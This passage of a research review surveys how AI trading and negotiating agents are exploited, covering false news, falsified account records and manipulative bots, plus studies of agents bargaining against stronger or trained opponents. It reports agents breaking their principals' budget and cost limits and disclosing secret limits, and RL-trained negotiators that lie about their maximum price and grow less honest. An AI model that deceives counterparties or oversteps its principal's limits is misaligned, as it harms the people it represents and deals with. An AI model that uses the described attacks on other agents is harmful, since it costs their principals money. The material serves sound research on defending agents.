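Manipulators stage similar opportunities with joke tokens known as meme coins, often to target copy traders, whose software automatically repeats the purchases of wallets with good records. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a manipulator with a well-known wallet can launch a coin, buy it through several new wallets that look independent, wait for copiers to push up the price, and sell to them. "Bump bots" buy and sell identical amounts to keep the coin on a trading site's front page, while other bots post enthusiastic comments. Checking the trades against a second data source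 would not expose the scheme, because every trade really happened.

Luo and colleagues argue that language models without special guidance often miss these patterns. Their system uses three language model agents to assess the coin, the wallet and the timing, using worked examples. On historical data from 6,000 coins, the wallets it selected earned an average of 14% per coin, and the researchers estimate that someone copying them would have earned 3%. The manipulators in the data had no chance to adapt to the system, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform against opponents who have studied it.

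A large trader can also use real sales to provoke an agent. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (September 2026), Wang and Saxena gave three models 300 shares each and showed them recent prices and their own profit or loss. With no news, DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen 6% and its position was already losing money. Google's gemini-3.5-flash sold in up to a third of cases after falls when it was losing money, but often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna never traded on price changes alone.

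The researchers then simulated a market with 400 agents that behaved like the DeepSeek model. A sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6% without the agents and by 6.7% with them. The simulated seller was not trying to exploit anyone, but a real one could sell to make the agents push the price down further, then buy the shares back for less.

### Falsified news, prices and account records

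An attacker can trigger selling by publishing a false story, without moving the price first. In the same study, the models read an unsourced, false report that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts. The DeepSeek and Google models sold every time and gpt-5.6-luna sold in 77% of cases, nearly always the whole position. In the simulated market, the headline alone lowered the price by 0.1%, but with 400 agents the price fell by more than 9%. Investors using the DeepSeek-based agents lost 5.2% of their holdings compared with keeping their shares.

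The same two researchers tested a wider range of fabrications in *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, October 2026). They mainly used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to trade 15 US stocks. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the agent's action or the number of shares. Fabricated market information succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 14% for planted instructions.

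Two brief stories, one about a chief executive's arrest and one about a finance chief who resigned after admitting to inflated revenue, changed the agent's decision every time on all 15 stocks. In a test on a single stock, the arrest story no longer changed any decisions once the researchers removed either its source or its urgent wording. An invented panel of technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it was about to buy.

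Newer models were also vulnerable. On five of the strongest attacks, GPT-5 changed its decision 45% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini. In a separate test on three stocks, false stories presented as ordinary headlines changed 46% of decisions by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 72% by Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude had ignored the same stories when they came at the end of the feed and were labeled as adversarial, so a test using only labeled stories would have made it look immune.

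An attack that changes an agent's decisions does not always lose the agent money. The researchers replayed two months of trading in six stocks with $10,000 of the agent's own money and $10,000 borrowed. Repeated false good news left the agent an average of $1,309 better off than without the attack, because prices happened to rise. Repeated false bad news cost it an average of $309. To profit, the attacker would also have to trade on the agent's reaction.

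The stories were fixed texts written without studying the agent, so these experiments did not involve an optimizing opponent, and a tailored attack might do better. Selling in response to some of the stories would have been reasonable if they had been true, but the agent had no way to check them.

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) falsified agents' records of their own accounts as well as news. They replayed the October 2025 market for about 100 Nasdaq stocks, with $5,000 of starting capital and no trading fees. They tested two agents, one that chose its own tools and steps and one that followed a fixed sequence. The paper does not name the underlying language models.

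| What the researchers falsified | Flexible agent's return, clean → attacked | Fixed-sequence agent's return, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Past trades in the agent's stored record | 7.81% → 1.88% | 0.99% → −0.17% |
| Current holdings shown to the agent | 7.81% → 9.83% | 0.91% → −61.02% |

In the worst case, the fixed-sequence agent always saw that it still held a stock, so it kept selling and built up a large bet against a rising market. The flexible agent always saw that it held none of a stock, so it kept buying, which happened to make money because the price rose.

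False news cut the flexible agent's return from 11.59% to 5.26%. The fixed-sequence agent earned 5.83% with false news, well above the 0.9% to 1.0% it earned in the clean runs reported for the other attacks. Yan and colleagues take the 5.83% return as a sign of partial resistance, but the discrepancy with the clean runs makes the comparison unreliable. The paper also gives only one result per condition, for a single month.

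An ordinary counterparty can publish a false story with only an account on a site that the agent reads, but it can't normally falsify the agent's account records, because that requires access to the operator's systems.

### Would doubt or inspection help?

Unlike a simple profit rule, a language model can assess why a trade looks so good or whether a report is true. In the experiments, models did this inconsistently.

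In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena replayed hoaxes that had moved real markets, including a 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account about explosions at the White House and a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. On these two, gpt-5.6-luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, and in 307 of those it answered that the news needed confirmation. But it sold all its shares every time it was given a fake press release modeled on one that crashed the shares of the technology company Emulex in 2000.

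Some apparent skepticism may only be memory of a famous hoax, which does not help against a new one. Given the 2013 tweet with Barack Obama's name in it, the Google model sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other answers mentioned the hack or described the tweet as a hoax. When "the President" replaced the name, the model sold in 96% of cases.

An agent may not question an implausible price either. In one test, *TradeTrap* showed the flexible agent false prices in which Microsoft and Apple each fell by about 60%. The agent treated both stocks as bargains and bought them. It sold everything after the prices "recovered" the next day, and a day later it acted as though it still owned the Apple shares.

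The way several models work together can also make them more likely to doubt false information. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, false information changed 75% of a single agent's decisions. The figure fell to 9% when three analyst agents assessed the market separately and another agent combined their views for the trader. It was 74% when the analysts debated among themselves instead, because they tended to end up agreeing on the false story.

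Being suspicious of large profits would probably not have protected jaredfromsubway. A return of 0.603 WETH on 0.602 is a gain of less than 0.2%, and each successful round gave a trader that learns from experience more reason to trust the pools. A skeptical agent would have had to check who created the tokens and what their contracts could do with an approval.

Language models can help find tokens whose code cheats their holders, for instance by blocking sales. *TrapHunter* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines them with conventional program analysis. The models assess whether unusual code looks malicious, and the system then tests the suspect code on a copy of the blockchain. Averaged across DeepSeek-v3, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-pro, 81.8% of its warnings on 269 real contracts were correct, and it found 85.4% of the traps. *RPHunter* (2025), a detector that learns from a token's code and transactions,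 reports that 90.7% of the 4,801 tokens it flagged as scams were correctly identified. The two systems were tested on different tokens and looked for different kinds of fraud, so the figures do not show which method is better.

*TrapHunter* might also have missed the jaredfromsubway trap. Its categories cover what a token does to its own supply, transfers and balances, but the bait tokens abused permission to spend a different asset. It also relies on source code, which an attacker does not have to publish.

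None of these experiments tested a language model and a fixed rule against the same bait. In the jaredfromsubway case, a better fixed rule that revoked any unused approval before the transaction ended would have prevented the loss, without the bot having to judge whether the opportunity was real.

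## Bargaining against a stronger or specially trained agent

An agent can give up most of the surplus in a negotiation to a counterparty that bargains better, even when the goods and offers are genuine. Most experiments on this let two ordinary language models bargain and find that one is more capable. In a few, researchers trained a model through thousands of practice negotiations, much as a real optimizing opponent would prepare.

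### A market run by Claude agents

The best evidence from trade in real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco named belongings they wanted to sell and things they might buy. Claude, the company's language model, interviewed them about prices and bargaining style. Each employee then had an agent that traded for them on the office's messaging system with a $100 budget, and nobody could step in once trading started.

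Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then a frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then exchanged the goods in person.

For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Gaps that large would occur by chance about 3% and 1.5% of the time, respectively. Each gap is roughly a fifth of the median price of $12, or an eighth of the mean price of $20.05. The mean is the fairer comparison because the gaps are averages. In one case, a seller got $65 for a broken bicycle with Opus and $38 for the same bicycle, from the same buyer, with Haiku. Bargaining may not explain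 the whole overall gap, since the agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have found better opportunities.

The people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. Participants gave deals by Opus agents an average rating of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, which is not clearly different from chance. They had seen the results of all four markets side by side, which an ordinary customer never does.

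Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more than other buyers. The reported significance level implies a margin of error of about $4 either way, so the instruction could have saved buyers as much as the better model did. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect.

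Anthropic says it did not make the market "especially competitive or adversarial". The participants were colleagues, some of whom asked their agents to be nice, and nobody tuned Opus to beat Haiku. The price gap therefore measures a difference in skill under mild conditions.

### Price gaps and broken budgets

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and real estate. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, on 50 products. The seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer knew the retail price and had a budget between 20% below wholesale and 20% above retail.

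In the baseline, DeepSeek-R1 bargained against itself. Weaker models then replaced it on one side. As buyers, GPT-3.5 and the smaller Qwen paid about 2% more than R1 did, and the larger Qwen paid about 1% more. R1 itself got an average discount of only 6.1%, so weaker buyers had little room to do worse. GPT-3.5 got 3.0%, about half as much.

Weak sellers lost more. Against an R1 buyer, GPT-3.5 received 14% less than R1 would have, the smaller Qwen model 8% less and the larger one 7% less. These percentages refer to the sale price, although the paper calls them a loss of earnings, so the loss of profit is proportionally greater. A seller with a cost of $60 who gets $86 instead of $100 loses 14% of the price but 35% of the profit. The comparison covers only the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. Their average price was about $1.4 million, so real estate must dominate the dollar figures.

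Some agents also broke the limits in their instructions. The smaller Qwen agreed to pay more than its budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while the other seven models did so in 0.4% to 4.8%. All these violations occurred when the budget was below the retail price. As a seller, the smaller Qwen accepted prices below its cost in 7.9% of cases, rising to almost 18.5% when the buyer's budget was also below that cost. Limits enforced outside the model, as in the DX Terminal Pro tournament, would have blocked these deals.

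When their budgets were above the retail price, several models sometimes paid more than retail, often after telling the seller their budget when asked. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of that difference is automatic, because a buyer with little money can only complete deals at low prices.

### More surplus, less evenly divided

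A more capable agent may help both sides by finding deals that a weaker one would miss. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with over 30 models in more than 5,000 games of dividing items, negotiating treaties or allocating a public budget. It measured capability mainly by the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

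More capable models increased the joint gain and also took more of the surplus from weaker counterparts. The shift from fair to exploitative play occurred within the range of current leading models. Gaps in capability mattered less in treaty negotiations than in the other two games. Giving a model more room to reason did not reliably improve its results.

A weaker party can end up better or worse off against a stronger counterparty than against an equal one. Suppose two equal agents would split $40 evenly, and a stronger counterparty raises the total to $50. If the counterparty takes 60% of the $50, the weaker party still gets $20. If it takes less than 60%, the weaker party gets more than $20, and if it takes 70%, the weaker party gets $15.

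*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) measured how buyers and sellers divided the surplus. Five models conducted 15,000 negotiations over consumer goods: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. In completed deals, o3 captured 47% of the surplus as a buyer and 77% as a seller, while Gemini 2.5 Flash captured 24% as a buyer. Across pairings of models, the buyer's share ranged from 12% to 62%.

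o3 bargained hard and still completed a larger share of its possible trades than any other model, both as a buyer and as a seller. As a seller, it opened with a high price and then made large concessions. Some items in the study cost the seller more than the buyer could pay, so no deal could benefit both. GPT-4.1 still sold to o3 at a loss in 11.5% of these cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%.

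None of these models had practiced against the others, so o3's results, like those in *Project Deal*, came from general ability.

### How to train a negotiator

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each one, and training makes the behavior that scored higher more likely. Bargaining suits this method because a program can compute the score from the final price, without a human judge.

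Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer this way. Buyer and seller both started as the same mid-sized model, Qwen3-30B, and only the buyer learned. A completed deal earned the buyer

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget, P the price and C the seller's cost. When a deal can benefit both sides, this is the buyer's share of the surplus. A failed negotiation earned 0, and an offer above the budget or a badly formatted message earned −1.

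The buyer negotiated eight times over each product, and training compared each result with the other seven:

A = (R − average R of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

Training made behavior with a positive A more likely and behavior with a negative A less likely. It ran for 60 rounds of 512 negotiations each, about 31,000 in total, over 802 products from Amazon.

Before training, the buyer made opening offers close to its budget. In the first 12 rounds it learned to open far lower, and for the next eight the seller often refused to deal. The buyer then raised its opening offers a little, and more deals went through. From about round 30 it lowered them again, but this time about 90% of negotiations succeeded. Liu and colleagues think the buyer had become more persuasive, though they did not test the effect of its wording separately from that of its prices.

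One test product was a cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56, and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer offered $50, then told the seller its maximum and paid $56. The trained buyer opened at $10, falsely told the seller it could go no higher than $30, and paid $30.

The researchers then tested several buyers on 128 new products, first against the Qwen seller used in training and then against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which the trained buyer had never met:

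| Buyer | Reward against Qwen seller | Deals completed | Reward against GPT-5.4 seller | Deals completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.766 | 92.0% | 0.408 | 75.0% |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 0.013 | 73.4% | −0.274 | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8% | 0.182 | 91.4% |

The Qwen seller is the clearest example here of a language model facing an optimizing opponent. The trained buyer captured 84% of the surplus in completed deals, compared with 24% for the untrained buyer and 44% for GPT-5.4. The experiment kept the seller from agreeing to prices below its cost, a mistake a weak seller might make on the open market.

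The paper's figures for the GPT-5.4 seller are inconsistent. It reports 0.408 as both the trained buyer's average reward over all negotiations and its share of the surplus in completed deals, but these should differ because a quarter of the negotiations failed. If 0.408 is the share in completed deals, the trained buyer's average reward was about 0.31, compared with about 0.17 for the GPT-5.4 buyer. The trained buyer did better than the GPT-5.4 buyer under either interpretation.

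The trained buyer had learned to beat one kind of seller and did much worse against a more stubborn one. When the researchers added a few sentences instructing the Qwen seller to refuse almost every offer, the buyer's reward fell from 0.766 to 0.117 and only 40% of negotiations ended in a deal. Despite the lost sales, the seller's share of all the available surplus rose from about 15% to at least 27%, on the reported averages. Other buyers did even worse against this seller, with GPT-5.4 earning almost nothing.

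### Training against a commercial model

Bergemann and colleagues trained two smaller Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, against the commercial model GPT-4.1. The Qwen3 models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. They then went through reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, sometimes as buyer and sometimes as seller.

Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus in most conditions. The 8-billion-parameter model's share rose from 22% to 41% when it was buying from GPT-4.1. But imitation also made most of the models more reluctant to close deals. The 14-billion-parameter model, selling to GPT-4.1, completed 97% of the possible deals before training but only 49% afterwards. Its share of the surplus in completed deals rose, but to no more than 68% in any price range, so it captured at most about a third of the surplus available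 across all negotiations, compared with 38% before.

Reinforcement learning then restored deal rates but undid the gains in surplus share. The 8-billion-parameter buyer's share fell back to 20%, and the 14-billion-parameter seller's ended at 40%, almost exactly where it had started. Training directly against GPT-4.1 therefore gave the models almost no advantage over it.

Bergemann and colleagues blame their reward for this result, so it shouldn't be taken as evidence that GPT-4.1 is hard to exploit. Up to 1.5 of the reward's 2.5 points were for well-formed messages and consistent offers, and only the last point depended on the surplus. A model earned none of that last point whether it sensibly walked away or accepted a loss, which they think pushed the models toward closing deals at any price.

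Their explanation is probably incomplete. Liu and colleagues also gave zero reward for walking away, and their buyer still learned to hold out, although it was explicitly penalized for exceeding its budget. In addition, the 8-billion-parameter buyer got worse at something it was rewarded for. Its share multiplied by its deal rate fell from about 28% of the available surplus after imitation to about 14% after reinforcement learning, so training did not bring it close to a best response. The two studies also differ in model size, training opponent and starting point, so we cannot tell which difference mattered most.

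### Trained buyers as victims

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen3-30B seller to profit from three copies of the buyer trained in the Qwen experiment. The buyers no longer learned. Each had a different secret budget and could not see the seller's conversations with the others. The seller had one item and seven messages, with at most three for any one buyer, so it had to choose how to divide them.

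If L is the list price, a successful sale earned the seller

R = min(1, (P − C) / (L − C))

A sale at cost earned 0 and a sale at or above the list price earned 1. Failing to reach a deal also earned 0, and pricing below cost or breaking the rules of the exchange earned −1.

The untrained seller priced below cost in about a quarter of negotiations, and the first 12 training steps almost eliminated this. Up to about step 30, the seller mainly learned to close more deals, though still for little profit. Over the rest of the 72 steps, it learned to hold out for high prices and to find the buyer with the largest budget.

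On new products, the trained seller earned an average of 0.580, compared with −0.151 for the untrained seller and 0.123 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with high reasoning, which also acted as a seller. GPT-5.1's low score shows that the trained buyers were tough opponents for a seller that had not trained against them. Training had made the buyers better at bargaining, but they still gave up far more to the seller that had trained against them.

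Some of the seller's gain came from choosing the right buyer rather than from bargaining better. It sold to the buyer with the largest budget in 99.5% of its deals, compared with 38% for GPT-5.1. Selling to the buyer who values an item most also creates more surplus to share. In one example, the seller had an item that cost it $18.75 and was listed at $34.99. It kept quoting the list price while the buyer with the largest budget, $38.37, raised its offer from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50. That buyer got only about 30% of the surplus but still paid less than its principal was willing to spend.

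In a second test, Liu and colleagues used five buyers with more varied budgets and let them choose their own opening offers. The trained seller's lead over GPT-5.1 shrank from 0.46 to 0.14. This test was easier for every seller because the richest buyer made the highest opening offer 64% of the time, whereas the first test kept all opening offers within a narrow range. The buyers came from the same training run as before, so the result does not show how the seller would do against a different model.

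By September 2026 the group had extended the method to a seller with several interchangeable products. *Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this seller equalled or outperformed models with around a trillion parameters, both in the surplus it captured and in matching products to buyers. It also did well in market structures and price ranges it had not encountered in training.

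### What a gap between two agents proves

The result between two untrained models sets a minimum for how much the weaker one can lose, because the best strategy against it would do at least as well. As a seller, o3 took 88% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68% from a copy of itself. Someone who wanted to exploit Flash could do that well by using o3 without any training. The tournament results don't show how much more a seller that had studied Flash would take.

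Training can make a model a better negotiator in general, not just better at exploiting one opponent. The Qwen models that imitated DeepSeek-R1 improved against two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, before they had practiced against either.

It is harder to tell whether the trained buyer's skill is general or partly specific to the seller it trained against. Its lead over the GPT-5.4 buyer was 0.36 against that seller and 0.23 or less against the GPT-5.4 seller, which is consistent with some of the skill being specific. But GPT-5.4 was a tougher seller for every buyer, and the trained buyer earned about twice as much as the GPT-5.4 buyer against each seller, which suggests a general skill. Training a second buyer against GPT-5.4 and testing both buyers against both sellers would help settle the question.

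The evidence so far that a trained negotiator can beat a leading commercial model comes from a buyer that practiced on a much weaker model. An opponent that practiced on GPT-5.4 itself could start from that buyer and should do at least as well. The failed attempt with GPT-4.1 suggests that such an opponent would still need a well-designed reward to do better than the buyer.

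## The bargaining habits that opponents exploit

An opponent can plan around an agent only if the agent responds predictably. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, listed by the machine learning conference ICLR, compares language model agents with computed equilibria in auctions, markets and public-goods games, and tests them against rational and adversarial opponents. The agents conceded too much and were vulnerable to anchoring, the pull of an early number on the final price. The listing has only an abstract, without model names or figures, so estimates of how much an agent loses through each habit have to come from other experiments.

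Most of those experiments pair two copies of the same model, so they seldom show how much an opponent would gain by studying the habit.

### Opening offers that decide the price

An opponent can exploit anchoring by opening with an extreme price. Suppose a buying agent bids $60 for an item worth $100 to its principal and always settles halfway between the first two offers. A seller who opens at $110 gets $85, and one who opens at $130 gets $95.

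Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, tested two leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for anchoring. Each model played 100 games against a copy of itself. The seller's cost was between 20 and 40, the buyer's value was between 60 and 80, and the seller always made the first offer. The researchers placed the first offer and the final price on a scale from the seller's cost to the buyer's value. The rank correlation between the two positions was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini, where 1 would mean that a higher first offer always went with a higher final price.

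These correlations may overstate the effect. Sellers often opened at 50 or another multiple of 5, whatever their cost. If every seller opened at 50 and every deal closed at 48, the two converted figures would still rise and fall together as costs and values changed, even though no opening offer had affected the price. Ríos and colleagues suggest that opponents could exploit the preference for round numbers, but a buyer learns less about a seller's cost from an opening that does not depend on it.

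In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, warranty and color. Each agent had random private weights that set how much each term mattered to it. In 123 deals for a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price proposed and had little to do with the weight either agent gave to price.

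Extreme opening offers also went with good results among newer models. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Against the other two companies' flagships, Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus and got 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Qwen3-Max tended to answer with its cost plus a margin when it was the seller, and it kept only 27%. Gemini may also have bargained better in other ways.

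None of these studies randomized the opening offer while holding everything else constant. Doing so would show how much each extra dollar in the opening offer adds to the final price.

### Knowing what the other side wants

A seller who knows that a buyer cares most about the warranty can give way on the warranty and ask for a higher price in return. Cosentino and colleagues tested whether agents do this by giving some of them a ranked list of the other side's priorities. They ran 100 negotiations per condition and scored each agent from 0, its walk-away point, to 1, its ideal deal:

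| Who had the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Knowing the buyer's priorities made the seller worse off. The effect may be larger than the table shows. If the scores cover only completed deals, as they do in the paper's second experiment, counting failed deals as zero lowers the seller's average from about 0.39 to 0.31 and leaves the buyer's almost unchanged.

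The agents understood the information but used it poorly when they made offers. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of the priorities that informed buyers attributed to the seller in their written reasoning were correct. But sellers tended to move toward what they thought the buyer wanted without gaining on their own priorities in the same offer. When the two sides preferred different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got almost the same price as those who did not, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

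The researchers found the same pattern with DeepSeek-R1. A buyer that knew about the pattern could list its demands openly and offer nothing in return, though the experiment did not test this.

### Revealing the limit

The simplest way to learn an agent's reservation price is to ask for it. In one test from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a seller wants $15,000 for a used Honda, will accept $12,000, and tells the agent to keep the lower figure secret. The buyer opens by asking for the lowest price the seller would take. Some of the buying agents described in the previous section revealed their budgets when sellers asked.

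*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four small OpenAI models with people who had negotiated the same house sale. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People settled at a median of $230,000, which split the $10,000 surplus evenly. Sellers run by GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini often disclosed their minimum price early, against their instructions. The median price was $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano and $226,300 for o4-mini. For GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini it was $225,000, which left the seller with none of the surplus.

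Some newer models still often disclose their principal's reservation price. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models released in 2025 and 2026, including versions of Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss, in consumer disputes and private sales. They stated the reservation price in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. Liu ran them with reasoning turned off or set low, so they may disclose it less often when they can reason at length.

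The counterparty in Liu's test was a program with fixed rules. If an agent stated its limit, the program offered exactly that amount and never improved on it. A simple rule-based agent normally won 70% of the achievable surplus, but it won none after Liu added one sentence stating its limit. This result follows from the program's rule, so it shows the most an agent can lose by disclosing its limit. Language model counterparties often fail to use a disclosed limit.

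An agent can also reveal its limit without stating it. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) lists response times, the size and pattern of concessions, and the number of rounds as clues. For example, an agent that concedes $10, then $5, then $2 is probably close to its limit. The paper considers a passive observer, and notes that a counterparty choosing its offers to probe for the limit could be more dangerous.

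### Conceding too much

An opponent can open far above the agent's limit and then make a large concession to a price that is still too high. In an example from *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 played both the buyer and the seller of an item that was worth $41.40 to the buyer and had cost the seller $35. The seller opened at $70, the buyer offered $32, and the seller came down to $55. The buyer accepted and lost $13.60, although its private reasoning included the calculation that 41.4 minus 55 is negative. The buyer was on the last of the four messages the rules allowed, but making no deal would have been better. The researchers chose the conversation as an illustration, so it does not show how often this happens.

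Liang and Xu measured how often agents agreed to loss-making contracts in 2,160 negotiations between copies of the same model. They told the agents to reject any contract that would lose money. One side still ended up with a loss-making contract in 36.2% of cases with GPT-4o-mini, 20.0% with Qwen2.5-14B and 2.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. This almost never happened with the six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro. In 109 of the 138 loss-making deals, the buyer had overestimated what it would earn from reselling the goods. This looks like a calculation error that better models mostly avoid.

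An agent can also concede too much while staying within its limit. Shah and colleagues varied each side's deadline and how good its alternatives were. A buyer with plenty of time and another good house available should concede slowly, but o4-mini conceded fastest in that position. GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000 whether the seller was in a strong or a weak position. A counterparty with few alternatives could therefore bargain as if it had many, and these agents would probably not use its weakness to get better terms.

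The same paper also reports that models concede too steadily, while people stand firm and then concede in short bursts. The evidence for this is weak. Shah and colleagues measured the pattern with an index on which human buyers scored 0.64 and GPT-4.1-mini buyers scored 0.008, and they interpreted the low score as over-compliance. But the GPT-4.1-mini buyers paid the lowest price the seller could accept. A buyer that opens at $225,000 and never moves can also score close to zero, so the low score may reflect firmness instead.

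### Trusting the other side's claims

A counterparty can lie about its costs, its budget or its other offers. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested how often agents mislead each other and how this affects prices. Agents buying and selling cheap groceries and household goods sent messages and made simultaneous offers. They traded at the midpoint of their offers once the buyer's reached the seller's. In some negotiations, one side knew both reservation prices, while the other knew only its own and the range containing its counterparty's.

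Economic theory predicts that the better-informed side should get most of the surplus. The opposite happened with all five models. In the table below, a second model, GPT-5.2, rated honesty and credulity from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral:

| Model (both sides) | Uninformed buyer's share | Uninformed seller's share | Informed side's honesty (seller, buyer) | Uninformed side's credulity (buyer, seller) |
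|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% | 1.09, 1.02 | 2.58, 2.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% | 1.04, 1.01 | 2.28, 2.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% | 1.20, 1.16 | 2.25, 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% | 1.13, 1.26 | 2.31, 2.51 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% | 1.25, 1.23 | 2.48, 2.69 |

The informed agents misled their counterparties but then made soft offers. The uninformed agents were somewhat trusting, but in about two thirds of negotiations their first offer was beyond anything the other side could accept, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides knew everything. They then conceded and still came out ahead. This resembles the car experiment, where sellers did worse after learning the buyer's priorities.

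An agent with a high credulity score therefore loses money only if the counterparty follows its false claims with hard offers, which these models did not do.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning to earn as much as possible against an untrained copy of itself. Trained buyers moved the price in their favor by 45% of the surplus when they faced sellers who did not know the buyer's reservation price. With the roles reversed, trained sellers gained 35% or 47%, depending on the training algorithm. In the 47% case, the average price was above the buyer's reservation price, so buyers would on average have been better off with no deal.

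Training for profit also reduced honesty, though nothing in the reward encouraged lying. The honesty score fell by 0.35 for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers. Prices shifted in the same direction in three higher price ranges outside the agents' training.

The researchers also tested some trained agents without messages, so each side saw only the other's offers. The trained buyer's price advantage fell from 22% of the surplus to 1%. This is the best evidence here that agents lose money by too readily believing what their counterparties write, because the buyer's advantage had come almost entirely from its messages. Trained sellers kept their price advantage without messages, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5%. The sellers apparently needed persuasive messages to get buyers to accept their high prices.

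The victim was a small model with its reasoning turned off, and a current frontier model may be harder to fool. Profit training can also backfire when both sides undergo it. A model trained in both roles closed fewer deals when it bargained with itself, which lost up to 14% of the available surplus.

Opponents can lie about their feelings as well as about facts. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) instructed GPT-4 to beg and pretend to be desperate, which raised its payoffs by 20% against an ordinary GPT-4. That model is long out of date, and the prompt was fixed rather than optimized against the opponent. *EvoEmo* (2025) uses evolutionary search to look for the sequence of displayed emotions that earns a negotiator the most.

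### Taking too long to agree

In Liang and Xu's negotiations between copies of the same model, the buyer knew how strong demand for its product was and the seller did not. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 under the equilibrium strategies.

Liang and Xu accounted for this delay by multiplying each side's profit by a fixed factor for every round after the first. A deal in the third round is therefore worth 81% of its first-round value with a factor of 0.9, and 16% with a factor of 0.4. After this adjustment, the agents kept 66.2% of the surplus, compared with 96.4% for the equilibrium strategies.

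The stronger models were generally slower. Qwen3-Max captured 98.7% of the surplus before the deductions but 50.8% after them because it took 3.75 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model, took 2.45 rounds and kept 79.3% after the deductions.

These losses depend on discount factors that the researchers chose. A round between two programs takes seconds, so delay may barely reduce a deal's value in practice unless a person has to approve each offer or the price is moving. Liang and Xu describe the discounted figure as a stress test.

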